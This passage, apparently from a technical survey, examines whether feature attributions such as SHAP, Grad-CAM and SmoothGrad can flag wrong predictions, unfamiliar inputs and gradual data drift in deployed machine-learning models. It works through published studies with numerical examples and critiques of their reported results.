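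On the images of letters and clothes, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP values) did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, which did better than raw gradients. Jha and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad.

The metric is attractive in practice mainly because it needs only the trained network, with no training data, ensemble or recording of normal operation. Choosing an alarm threshold would still take some normal examples. Scoring a prediction takes one attribution map and *S* extra forward passes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include the metric among the confidence measures in a safety-assurance report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The metric doesn't apply directly to a steering network, which outputs an angle instead of a label. An engineer would have to choose a tolerance, such as one degree, and count the copies whose steering angle stays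 within that tolerance of the original.

### Stable errors

A confidence of 1 means that the label survives when influential features disappear. It doesn't mean that the label is right.

Suppose the boat network is given an image of a white tent on a beach. The tent's outline resembles a large sail above a hull, and there is plenty of sea and sky, so the four features have the values 1.5, 2, 2 and 2, and the score is 8.5. The selection probabilities are the same as before, because in a linear model the ratio *A*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ is the weight. Removing the sail leaves a score of 4, and removing any other feature leaves a higher score, so every copy keeps the label "boat" and the confidence is 1. The metric would therefore accept this wrong prediction, although it would flag the correct prediction for the real boat.

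Errors like this are common when two classes look alike or when a network has learned a wrong rule thoroughly. The metric can find errors that depend on a small detail, but it will miss errors supported by much of the image. Only a test on ordinary images, comparing the confidence of right and wrong labels within MNIST or ImageNet, could show how many errors are of each kind. Jha and colleagues do not report this comparison.

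### Missing zeros in unfamiliar images

Detecting foreign images such as the letters and clothes doesn't require altered copies. *GAIA* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradients of the class score with respect to the network's internal feature maps, the same gradients that Grad-CAM averages. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images and far fewer are for unfamiliar ones. Their explanation is that a feature that contributes nothing to a prediction should have no importance, but when an image is unfamiliar, the network gives some importance to almost every feature.

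To compute the first alarm score, GAIA-Z, the program finds the share of positions in each feature map that have a non-zero gradient. It then squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root. With two feature maps and shares of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is √(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.22. If an unfamiliar image raises the shares to 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.92.

The second score, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each feature map and takes all classes into account, not just the predicted one. Unfamiliar images tend to produce more extreme averages.

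The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method caught with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In the softmax column, the signal is the network's highest class probability.

| Familiar images and network | Softmax | Best other rival | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 49% | 74% | 87% | 97% |
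| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 54% | 63% | 81% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 17% | 25% | 31% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 19% | 34% | 64% | 61% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 23% | 68% | 63% | 47% |

Both scores did much better than softmax, so gradients contain information about unfamiliar images that the output probability lacks. On ImageNet, however, the scores no longer beat the other methods, and the best method was ASH, which prunes the network's activations. Chen and colleagues also report that the scores did worse on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

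The averages combine very different results for different kinds of unfamiliar image. With the WideResNet40 network for CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z detected 85% of a set of house numbers, which are obviously different from the training images, but only 13% of TinyImageNet, whose small photographs of everyday things are much like those in CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour method detected 29% of the TinyImageNet photographs.

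GAIA also shows how much information an ordinary attribution map can discard. On ImageNet, GAIA-A caught 29% of unfamiliar images when it used the predicted class alone, compared with 63% when it used all classes. SmoothGrad would probably erase the zeros that GAIA-Z counts, because the average gradient over 20 noisy copies is exactly zero only if the gradients are all zero or happen to cancel out.

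If an image belongs to a class the network never learned, every available label is wrong, so detecting such images prevents some errors. But these tests don't cover mistakes on images from familiar classes.

### Comparing a map with a reference

A more direct way to find abnormal maps is to compare each map with a stored normal one. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that judge a patient's skeletal maturity from scans of a joint at the base of the skull. The method averages Grad-CAM maps to make a reference, then compares each new scan's map with it using seven similarity measures, including overlap and correlation. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses the seven numbers to accept or reject the map.

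Of the 586 maps in the test set, 274 came from networks trained for the task and 312 from networks trained on X-rays for planning underbite treatment. The random forest classified 87.5% of the maps correctly, with an AUC of 0.935. Always choosing the larger group would have been right 53% of the time.

The individual measures separated the groups less clearly. To calculate the overlap, Halimi Milani and colleagues mark the pixels above each map's median, about half of the image. Two unrelated masks of this size share about a third of their combined area. The average overlap with the reference was 32% for the misapplied networks, which is chance level, and 46% for the suitable ones. Some maps from suitable networks had a strong negative correlation with the reference.

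The method in this experiment detects networks used on a task they weren't trained for, but it does not identify individual wrong answers. The networks trained for the task were right on only 73% to 80% of scans, so the "acceptable" group probably contains many maps of wrong answers.

Simpler methods also did better at the same task. When Halimi Milani and colleagues replaced the Grad-CAM maps with activations from the network's first layer, accuracy rose to 99.4%. They also trained a network with an extra class for irrelevant X-rays, and it recognised all of them, although it had seen the same kind of irrelevant image in training. A hospital that wants to catch scans of the wrong type therefore has little reason to compute attributions.

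### Entropy and baseline drift

A monitor can also do without a reference map and measure how concentrated the attributions are. In *TriGuard*, Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) use attribution entropy. They divide the absolute value of each attribution by the total, which gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1, and calculate

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one pixel has all the attribution. With four pixels, it is 1.39 if they have equal shares and 0.94 if the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

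The maximum entropy grows with the number of inputs, so entropies from different datasets are not directly comparable. The maximum is 6.66 for an MNIST image, which has 784 values, and 8.03 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. Mahato and colleagues found higher entropy on CIFAR-10 and suggest that its images are more complex, but some of the difference may come from image size.

They computed the average entropy for 15 combinations of network and dataset, using Integrated Gradients, and found a correlation of −0.45 with the error under adversarial attack. This would mean that networks with concentrated attributions are easier to fool. Similarly, concentrated attributions went with collisions in Yang and colleagues' driving planners, described above.

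However, the error figures are suspect. One network is wrong on 43% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, yet its reported error under attack is 0%, and an attack can't make a network more accurate. The column probably contains accuracy under attack, which Mahato and colleagues list among the quantities they recorded. If so, the conclusion reverses, and the networks with scattered attributions are easier to fool, which would agree with the expectation behind ThirdEye.

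Either way, the correlation is weak evidence. With 15 points, −0.45 is not significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to about −0.28 after subtracting each dataset's average from the printed figures. Each point also describes a whole network, so the correlation wouldn't show that entropy separates a network's right answers from its wrong ones.

Mahato and colleagues' other measure, the Attribution Drift Score, is the distance between two Integrated Gradients maps of the same image, one with a black baseline and one with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. Despite its name, it does not measure change over time. A high score means the explanation depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Its correlation with the attack figures was 0.00. The scores may also be unreliable, because the paper gives both 2.93 and 16.64 for what appears to be the same kind of network with the same training.

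### A direct test on skin lesions

*Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether attributions separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Its classifiers sort photographs of skin lesions into three diagnoses. For each photograph, the method computes a Grad-CAM map for every diagnosis and assigns each pixel to the diagnosis with the highest value there. The combined map shows when part of a lesion supports a diagnosis other than the predicted one.

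They then compare the highlighted area with the outline of the lesion. Attribute sensitivity is the share of the lesion that the highlighted area covers, and the attribute false positive rate is the share of the surrounding skin it covers. If the highlighted area covers 800 of a lesion's 1,000 pixels and 900 of the 9,000 pixels outside it, the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%.

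MobileNet, a small convolutional network, got about 80% of diagnoses right when these measures were within their normal range, and about 30% when they were outside it. A gap this large would be very useful to a clinic, which could send cases outside the normal range to a dermatologist.

The gap varied between networks. Paxton and colleagues measured the correlation between attribute sensitivity and accuracy on two collections of photographs, ISIC 2017 and ISIC 2019. It was 0.48 and 0.69 for MobileNet, but 0.35 and −0.12 for a vision transformer. For the transformer on ISIC 2019, good coverage of the lesion did not indicate a correct diagnosis.

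Paxton and colleagues also trained a second classifier to decide whether to accept each diagnosis, and tested it on photographs with five levels of blur. It accepted 82% to 96% of the correct diagnoses and rejected 66% to 89% of the wrong ones, depending on the network, the dataset and the blur. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and that the classifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. A doctor would then review 240 rejected diagnoses, of which 160 would be wrong, and the other 40 wrong diagnoses would be accepted.

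Attributions may contribute little to this success. The second classifier used the two attribution measures and the network's own class probabilities as inputs, and Paxton and colleagues don't show its results without the attribution measures. It performed best for the vision transformer on ISIC 2019, where the attribution measures had almost no correlation with accuracy, so its success there probably came mostly from the class probabilities.

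In their one comparison of the normal range with the probabilities, Paxton and colleagues found that diagnoses within the range were more often correct than diagnoses with a probability above 50%. But 50% is a lenient threshold when there are three possible diagnoses. A fair comparison would raise the threshold until both methods accepted the same number of photographs.

The method also requires the location of the lesion. ISIC 2019 has no lesion outlines, so Paxton and colleagues trained another network to draw them. If that network outlines the wrong patch of skin, a correct diagnosis can look abnormal.

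### Wrong answers with normal maps

In one of Paxton and colleagues' own examples, the classifier gave a wrong diagnosis even though its Grad-CAM map lay neatly on the lesion. Similarly, a dermatologist can look at the right spot and still mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole. The approach is limited because a map shows where the influential pixels are, but not how the network used them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, looked for a similar effect with false labels. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had trained on the correct label. For all the attribution methods they tested, the two maps were alike, with a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. (This measure compares the visual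 structure of two images, and identical images score 1.)

The result is less damning than it looks. The network's accuracy on its training data was 93%, so it may have learned only a minority of the false labels. It presumably still classified the other mislabeled images correctly, so their maps should look normal.

The same study compared maps of clothing images from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Many of the maps looked alike. Raw gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.57 to 0.70, and SmoothGrad maps 0.46 to 0.54. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution, the rankings from different networks had almost no correlation for either method. A monitor that compares maps by visual structure may therefore miss an abnormal map that a comparison of pixel rankings would detect.

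Adebayo and colleagues found that people did not make good use of the maps. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and showed them images, predicted labels and maps. The participants rejected most of the defective classifiers, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. That doesn't help in a hospital, which needs a monitor because nobody has checked the label yet.

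A correct prediction can also come with an abnormal map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) note in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that small, even imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter its attribution map without changing the prediction.

### Spurious correlations

Some errors come from a spurious correlation, in which a feature often appears with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If most X-rays of young children carry a certain hospital's tag, a network may learn to estimate age from the tag. It will do well until it sees an adult's X-ray with the same tag.

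Maps can expose a network's reliance on the background if someone knows what to look for. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed all the birds against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could classify scenes with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the background.

A network's reliance on a spurious feature is harder to detect when nobody suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They made some networks depend on a visible tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and checked that adding the feature to an image changed the prediction at least 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks that ignored these features.

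The visible tag caused many false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.66 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.53 in networks that ignored it. For the dogs it was 0.76 and 0.73, and for the knees 0.49 and 0.48. A map that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably.

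Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag and judged that the maps gave no conclusive sign of reliance on it. Their measurements don't fit this judgment well, because SmoothGrad maps from normal and tag-dependent networks had a similarity of only 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak on the paper's scale. But this difference may have nothing to do with the tag. Two normal networks from separate training runs could differ just as much, and a similarity of 0.4 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

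The 2022 study also had 200 participants rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they didn't know about possible spurious features, their median rating for a defective classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation. The maps made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a neural network. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They used 140 of these 200 networks to teach the judge to tell the two groups apart from a single Integrated Gradients map, and the other 60 to test it.

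On dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, the judge was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 3dshapes, which shows coloured solids in a room, it was right 99% to 100% of the time. It still did better than chance on images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the affected class, scoring 59% to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes.

This is good news for automatic monitoring, because a monitor is also a program and doesn't depend on what a person can see. But the artefact in these experiments was not entirely unknown, because the judge had trained on dozens of networks with exactly the same flaw. A developer who could supply those networks would already know about the problem. Cardozo and colleagues also tested whether a network has a flaw, not whether a particular answer is wrong, and a network that relies on a hospital tag still gets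 many answers right.

A runtime monitor like ThirdEye can also misjudge such predictions, because it learns what is normal from the deployed network's own maps. If the tag appears in the nominal X-rays and the network relies on it, a bright spot on the tag is part of the normal pattern. The network would then misclassify the adult's X-ray with the tag, but the map would look normal. The monitor is more likely to flag an X-ray without the tag, which the network may well classify correctly.

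## Changes in attributions as a sign of slow drift

A model that is slowly getting worse may never produce an output that looks odd by itself. To detect the decline, a monitor compares batches of attributions, such as last month's with those from the launch. Most of this research uses tabular data instead of images. A column in a table keeps its meaning from month to month, but the same pixel may show road in one frame and sky in the next.

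Suppose a courier firm predicts how many hours each job will take. Its model adds a map service's estimate of the driving time, *x*₁, to the customer's usual unloading time, *x*₂. The model also receives the outside temperature, *x*₃, but gives it no weight:

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0 × *x*₃

At launch, the firm works in a city. Driving times range from 0 to 1 hour and unloading times from 1 to 2 hours, with all values equally likely.

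Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, distinguish several changes that can follow:

- In an input shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, for example because the firm accepts jobs further away. Each feature can also keep its own distribution while the combinations change, as when long drives start to go with long unloading times.
- In a prediction shift, the distribution of the model's outputs changes.
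- In a concept shift (another name for concept drift), the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers changes.
- In an explanation shift, the distribution of the attributions changes although the model is the same.

### A classifier as the test

To measure explanation shift, Mougan and colleagues train a second model to tell old attributions from new ones:

1. Take reference rows from the same source as the training data, but not the rows the model trained on. Compute the attribution of every feature in every row, for example with SHAP.
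2. Do the same for the new rows, with the same model.
3. Label the reference rows 0 and the new rows 1.
4. Train a classifier on half of all the rows to predict these labels from the attributions alone.
5. Measure the classifier's AUC on the other half.

If the two batches have similar attributions, a classifier trained to tell them apart does no better than chance, and its AUC is about 0.5. The test doesn't need correct answers from the new period, because the classifier's labels only record which batch each row came from. If the classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, its weights also show which features' attributions changed.

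The AUC varies by chance even when nothing has changed. With 500 test rows from each batch, its standard deviation is about 0.018, so an AUC of 0.52 could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 rows from each, the standard deviation is about 0.0018, so an AUC of 0.51 would be overwhelming evidence of a shift, though the shift might be too small to matter. A developer can find the normal range by running the test on two batches from the reference period.

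Detection also depends on the choice of classifier. A logistic regression responds mainly to changes in the average attributions, so it can miss a change that only spreads them out. Mougan and colleagues tried 42 combinations of algorithms for the monitored model and the classifier on one shift, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63.

### Three shifts in the courier model

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the reference data. In the courier model, the attributions are *x*₁ − 0.5 for driving, *x*₂ − 1.5 for unloading and 0 for temperature.

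Suppose the temperature drops by 20 degrees in winter, but the model ignores temperature. A test on the inputs raises an alarm, although the temperature's attribution is still 0 and the predictions are as good as before. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 50,000 rows, where shifting an irrelevant feature caused no detectable change in the outputs or attributions. A real model may give such a feature a small weight by accident. With a weight of 0.01, the cold would lower every prediction by 0.2 hours, and the temperature's attribution would change too.

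Next, the firm moves to the countryside, where drives take 1 to 2 hours and unloading takes 0 to 1 hour. Compare two jobs:

| Job | Driving | Unloading | Prediction | Attribution of driving | Attribution of unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Countryside | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | +1.2 | −1.1 |

Over the whole batch, the average attribution of driving rises from 0 to 1, and that of unloading falls from 0 to −1. The two changes cancel, so the distribution of the predictions does not change. A monitor that uses only the outputs misses the move, while the classifier separates the attributions perfectly. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of the predictions also changes the distribution of the attributions.

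In this example, though, monitoring attributions has no advantage over monitoring inputs, because either input column would also show the move immediately. In a linear model with independent features, the attributions are the inputs, recentred and rescaled, with unused features set to zero. The alarm also doesn't mean that the model is wrong, since driving plus unloading is still the right answer in the countryside.

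Mougan and colleagues also report a simulation in which the outputs stay identical while the attributions differ. They say their simulations use boosted decision trees, but this one probably used a linear model, because trees could not produce that result. A tree splits only between values in its training data, so it treats all drives longer than an hour alike, and all unloading times below an hour alike. It would predict about two hours for every country job, so the outputs would bunch at that value.

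Finally, suppose roadworks double the real driving times in the city, but the map service doesn't update its estimates. The correct answer is now 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, so the city job in the table takes 2.5 hours instead of 2.1. The average prediction is half an hour too short. But the inputs and the model haven't changed, so the attributions haven't either, and the AUC will stay near 0.5 for as long as the roadworks last.

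Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the firm does get the correct answers, it can train a new model on recent jobs and compare its attributions with the old model's. The comparison would show that driving now counts for more, but the firm could then use the same answers to measure the old model's accuracy directly.

### Synthetic and census data

Attributions have a clearer advantage when a model combines features. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict roughly *x*₁ × *x*₂, where the two features were independent and averaged zero. SHAP divides the product equally, so each feature's attribution is about *x*₁*x*₂/2. They then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between the features, which left each feature's distribution unchanged but raised its average attribution from 0 to 0.1. With 50,000 rows, tests on the attributions clearly detected the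 change, while tests on the separate inputs did not.

The average output also rises, from 0 to 0.2, so an output monitor should catch this shift too. One did in a similar experiment by Mougan and colleagues, who added a third feature to the target and raised the correlation in steps from 0 to 1.

They also used US census data. They trained a model to predict income from data on white people, then tested it on batches with a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The model's inputs did not include ethnicity.

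The table shows the correlation between each signal and the size of the shift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one input feature at a time, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved.

| Signal | Linked features, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
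| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wasserstein on outputs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The attributions did well in every column, but so did the Wasserstein distance, which needs only the model's outputs. A plain input test did slightly better on the new group. The classifier on inputs may have scored only 0.18 because it was also a logistic regression, which could not detect a change that affects only the correlation between features.

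A high correlation doesn't prove that a signal is sensitive either, because an AUC that rose linearly from 0.50 to only 0.51 would have a correlation of 1.

An advantage of attributions is that they depend on which inputs the model uses. Mougan and colleagues trained models on Californian data from 2014 and applied them to several states in 2018. For predicting income, the attributions for Puerto Rico differed most from those for California, mainly because of place of birth. For predicting long commutes, those for Kansas differed most. In another experiment, a new group in the data barely changed the attributions of decision trees with one or two levels, but changed those of deeper trees more. A test of the inputs alone would give the same result for all of these models.

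None of this shows that the models became less accurate, and Mougan and colleagues write that their method cannot predict a loss of performance. Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), treats deterioration as a separate problem and addresses it with uncertainty estimates.

### Images and text

In *Detecting Covariate Drift with Explanations*, Castle, Schwarzenberg and Pourvali compared batches of Input×Gradient attributions from neural networks, leaving SmoothGrad for future work. They measured the difference between batches with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rather than a trained classifier. MMD compares the similarity of items within each batch with the similarity of items across the two batches. The program then shuffles the items between the batches many times and reports a shift if at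 most 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the original.

Castle and colleagues used a network that classified MNIST digits, and they shifted, rotated and rescaled the digits slightly or changed them with an adversarial attack. Another network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and an attack altered the reviews' wording. The rival tests used the raw inputs, compressed versions of them, or the network's class probabilities.

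Castle and colleagues ran each test 15 times on batches of between 10 and 1,000 items. The attributions generally revealed the shift with about a tenth as many items as the other signals needed. A monitor that needs 20 images instead of 200 could therefore raise its alarm in a tenth of the time.

However, Castle and colleagues altered every item in the new batch, whereas slow drift may begin with a few unusual items among many normal ones. Two of their three shifts were deliberate attacks. The attack on the digits follows a network's gradient, so a gradient-based map is unusually well suited to detecting it. Castle and colleagues also didn't track the networks' accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the alarm would have come before any harm.

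### Attribution rankings in production

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered businesses a simpler kind of attribution monitoring through SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. Its guide *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a check that ranks features by their average attribution and compares the live ranking with the one from training. The check scores the comparison with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a search-ranking measure that gives the top places the most weight.

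The guide's example is a model for college admissions:

| Feature | Attribution in training | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| School grades | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The program puts the features in their live order, takes each one's training attribution, and divides it by the base-2 logarithm of its place plus one:

DCG = 0.05/log₂2 + 0.50/log₂3 + 0.70/log₂4 ≈ 0.715

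The same sum in the training order gives the best possible value:

iDCG = 0.70/log₂2 + 0.50/log₂3 + 0.05/log₂4 ≈ 1.040

NDCG is the ratio of the two, 0.69. SageMaker raises an alert below 0.90, so it would flag this complete reversal.

It would not flag a smaller change that might matter just as much. If only the SAT score and school grades swap places, NDCG is 0.93. NDCG uses only the order of the live attributions, so it would be exactly 1 even if they shrank to 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05 in the original order. In Mougan and colleagues' tests, NDCG often stopped responding once the new group made up 20% to 40% of the data.

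Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that feature rankings can stay the same while a model fails. When they added random noise to a synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but the five features with the highest SHAP values stayed in the same order. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, strong drift in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the drift, so a ranking of those five did not show its role.

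The noise in these experiments made the recorded inputs less accurate without changing the correct answers. The model could therefore use the same features as before but perform worse, much like the courier model with out-of-date driving times. Zafar and colleagues call this covariate drift, but the noise also changes the relationship between inputs and answers.

Their results are stronger evidence against using rankings than against using attributions in general, because they didn't test the full distributions that Mougan and colleagues compare. Rankings can also change when a model's performance barely does. On a consumer spending dataset, another kind of noise lowered a random forest's AUC only from 0.870 to 0.866, but just one of its top three features kept its rank.

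Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals, including tests on the inputs and the model's confidence. Their monitor raised an alert in all 22 experiments, even for a credit model whose AUC had not changed. They acknowledge that it may cause alert fatigue and needs testing on cases where it should not raise an alert.

AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features and suggests open-source monitoring tools as a replacement. The closure applies to the whole service, so it isn't evidence against attribution monitoring in particular.

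### Do attributions move before accuracy falls?

Attributions can give early warning only if they change while the model still works. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that predicts which emergency patients at a Southampton hospital will need admission. The model's AUC was 0.856 before the COVID-19 pandemic and 0.826 during it. Around the first lockdown, the SHAP values of respiration rate and mode of arrival rose relative to those of other features. The model's weekly AUC had not yet fallen significantly in the first weeks of the pandemic.

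This order of events is encouraging, but Duckworth and colleagues set no alarm threshold and measured no lead time. The attribution of respiration rate had also peaked the previous December, possibly because of flu, while the model's performance was stable. A threshold low enough to catch the pandemic might have caused a false alarm then. Attendances also dropped during the pandemic, which made weekly accuracy estimates noisier and a small decline harder to detect.

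Hemachandran and Anand (2026), in *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*, report that in software that detects network attacks, attributions changed two time windows before performance did. But they retrained the model in each window, which could itself have changed the attributions. They also ordered the data with artificial timestamps, so a lead of two windows doesn't correspond to any real length of time.

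Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this question directly on a fixed model, registering their predictions in advance. The model classifies graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. For each graph, it outputs a set of possible labels designed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. They count the model as failing when the share of sets containing the correct label drops, and they measure lead time in steps of the data stream.

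Changes in attributions should give early warning of failure only if the model has a fallback. Suppose a steering network can follow either the lane markings or the kerb. As the markings fade, its attributions move to the kerb, but the car still drives well. It fails only when the kerb disappears too, so the warning time runs from the shift in attributions to the loss of the kerb. In the synthetic graphs, pattern A corresponds to the lane markings and pattern B to the kerb.

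The alarm score measures how much attribution the edges that mattered most at the start have lost. A naive version that compares edges by their node numbers jumped by 0.69 when Szandala and Raczkowski merely renumbered the nodes. They reduced the jump to zero by grouping edges according to how well connected the nodes at their ends are.

Each type of drift had 30 runs:

| What changes | Median time of the alarm |
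|---|---|
| A thins out, then B | 9 steps before failure |
| A's nodes disappear, then B weakens | 13 steps before |
| A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear, then B weakens | 8 steps before |
| A's edges take a detour through new nodes, then B weakens | 14 steps after |
| A and B collapse together | 1 step after |
| Harmless edges appear | no alarm |
| Background edges multiply and the model fails | no alarm |

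With a second score, which measures how the attributions redistribute, the alarm came 8.5 steps early instead of late. Szandala and Raczkowski added this score after seeing the failure, so the result is weaker evidence than the others.

The results fit the fallback explanation well. Of the 30 models, 18 could classify the graphs almost perfectly without A. For these 18, the alarm came a median of 29 steps early when A's nodes disappeared. For the other 12, the typical alarm in the gradual drifts came 3.5 steps late. A developer could check for a fallback before launch, but would have to guess which feature will fade.

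A simple comparison of how many edges each node has also gave early warning. Its median lead across all the harmful runs was 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main attribution score, when both thresholds were set to avoid false alarms on the harmless change. The comparison caught every failure caused by background edges, all of which the attributions missed.

Szandala and Raczkowski then added artificial drift to real Bitcoin transactions. They first removed each transaction's best-connected neighbour, and later made illegal transactions imitate legal ones. The attribution monitor raised an alarm 27 steps before the model failed, and the edge count did so 32 steps before. Much of this lead time comes from the experiment's design, because they scheduled the harmful change to start after the visible one. In 15 runs without drift, the attribution monitor raised no false alarms and the edge count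 raised two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The transaction data also contain a real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. The model stopped recognising illegal transactions reliably, but the attribution scores triggered no alarm in any of the 15 runs. Szandala and Raczkowski had not expected advance warning of such an abrupt change. They found no natural gradual decline in the data to test the monitor on.

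## How much the choice of attribution method matters

ThirdEye's driving results all rely on one attribution method, SmoothGrad. Stocco and colleagues warned that other methods might change the tool's effectiveness and left the comparison to future work. A developer building a similar monitor therefore can't tell whether SmoothGrad's 20 gradient computations per frame work better than a single computation would.

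The evidence on how much the attribution method matters is limited for other monitors. Yang and colleagues' collision predictor lost ten points of AUC when they changed the attribution method. Jha and colleagues found that DeepSHAP did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, but they did not try SmoothGrad.

The most systematic comparison of attribution methods is in *E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026), which monitors the attributions of a network intrusion detector, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. *E2D2* tests raw gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad in 48 configurations, on five datasets with four kinds of drift each.

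### From attributions to a drift score

The detector is an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild records of harmless traffic, each with 20 features. Its reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score, and the attribution method estimates each feature's influence on that score. E2D2 then looks for changes in these attributions over time:

1. Divide each attribution by the feature's normal variation. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median in harmless reference traffic.
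2. Collect the records into windows of 500, with a new window every 250 records.
3. Keep all the records in the window, only those with ordinary anomaly scores, or only those with scores above the 95th percentile of the reference traffic.
4. Find the median attribution *μ*ₜ(*j*) of each feature *j* in window *t*.
5. Compare it with the feature's reference median *μ*₀(*j*) and reference MAD *m*₀(*j*), both from the first five windows, and limit the result to between −10 and 10:

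 *z*ₜ(*j*) = [*μ*ₜ(*j*) − *μ*₀(*j*)] / max(*m*₀(*j*), 0.05)

6. Combine the 20 shifts into one drift score, either by averaging the five largest absolute values or by taking the largest alone.
7. Raise an alarm if the drift score exceeds the median score of the reference period by more than two MADs.

Suppose a feature's median attribution rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its reference MAD is 0.2. Dividing the change by the MAD gives a shift of 3. If the next four shifts are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average of the five is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The average is more sensitive to drift spread over several features, and the maximum to a strong change in one.

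Nugraha and Bauschert created drift halfway through each stream of traffic. The table shows the results of their default configuration, which uses raw gradients, all records and the average of the five largest shifts. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight.

| Drift | F1 | False alarms per 100 normal windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features gradually double | 0.739 | 51.6 | 0.909 |
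| Real attacks replace 30% of the records | 0.757 | 52.9 | 0.851 |
| Noise alters the attacks in mixed traffic | 0.678 | 23.6 | 0.773 |
| Five features shift abruptly | 0.809 | 50.4 | 0.961 |

The average F1 is 0.746. An alarm that fires on every window would score about 0.67, because roughly half of the windows come after the drift begins.

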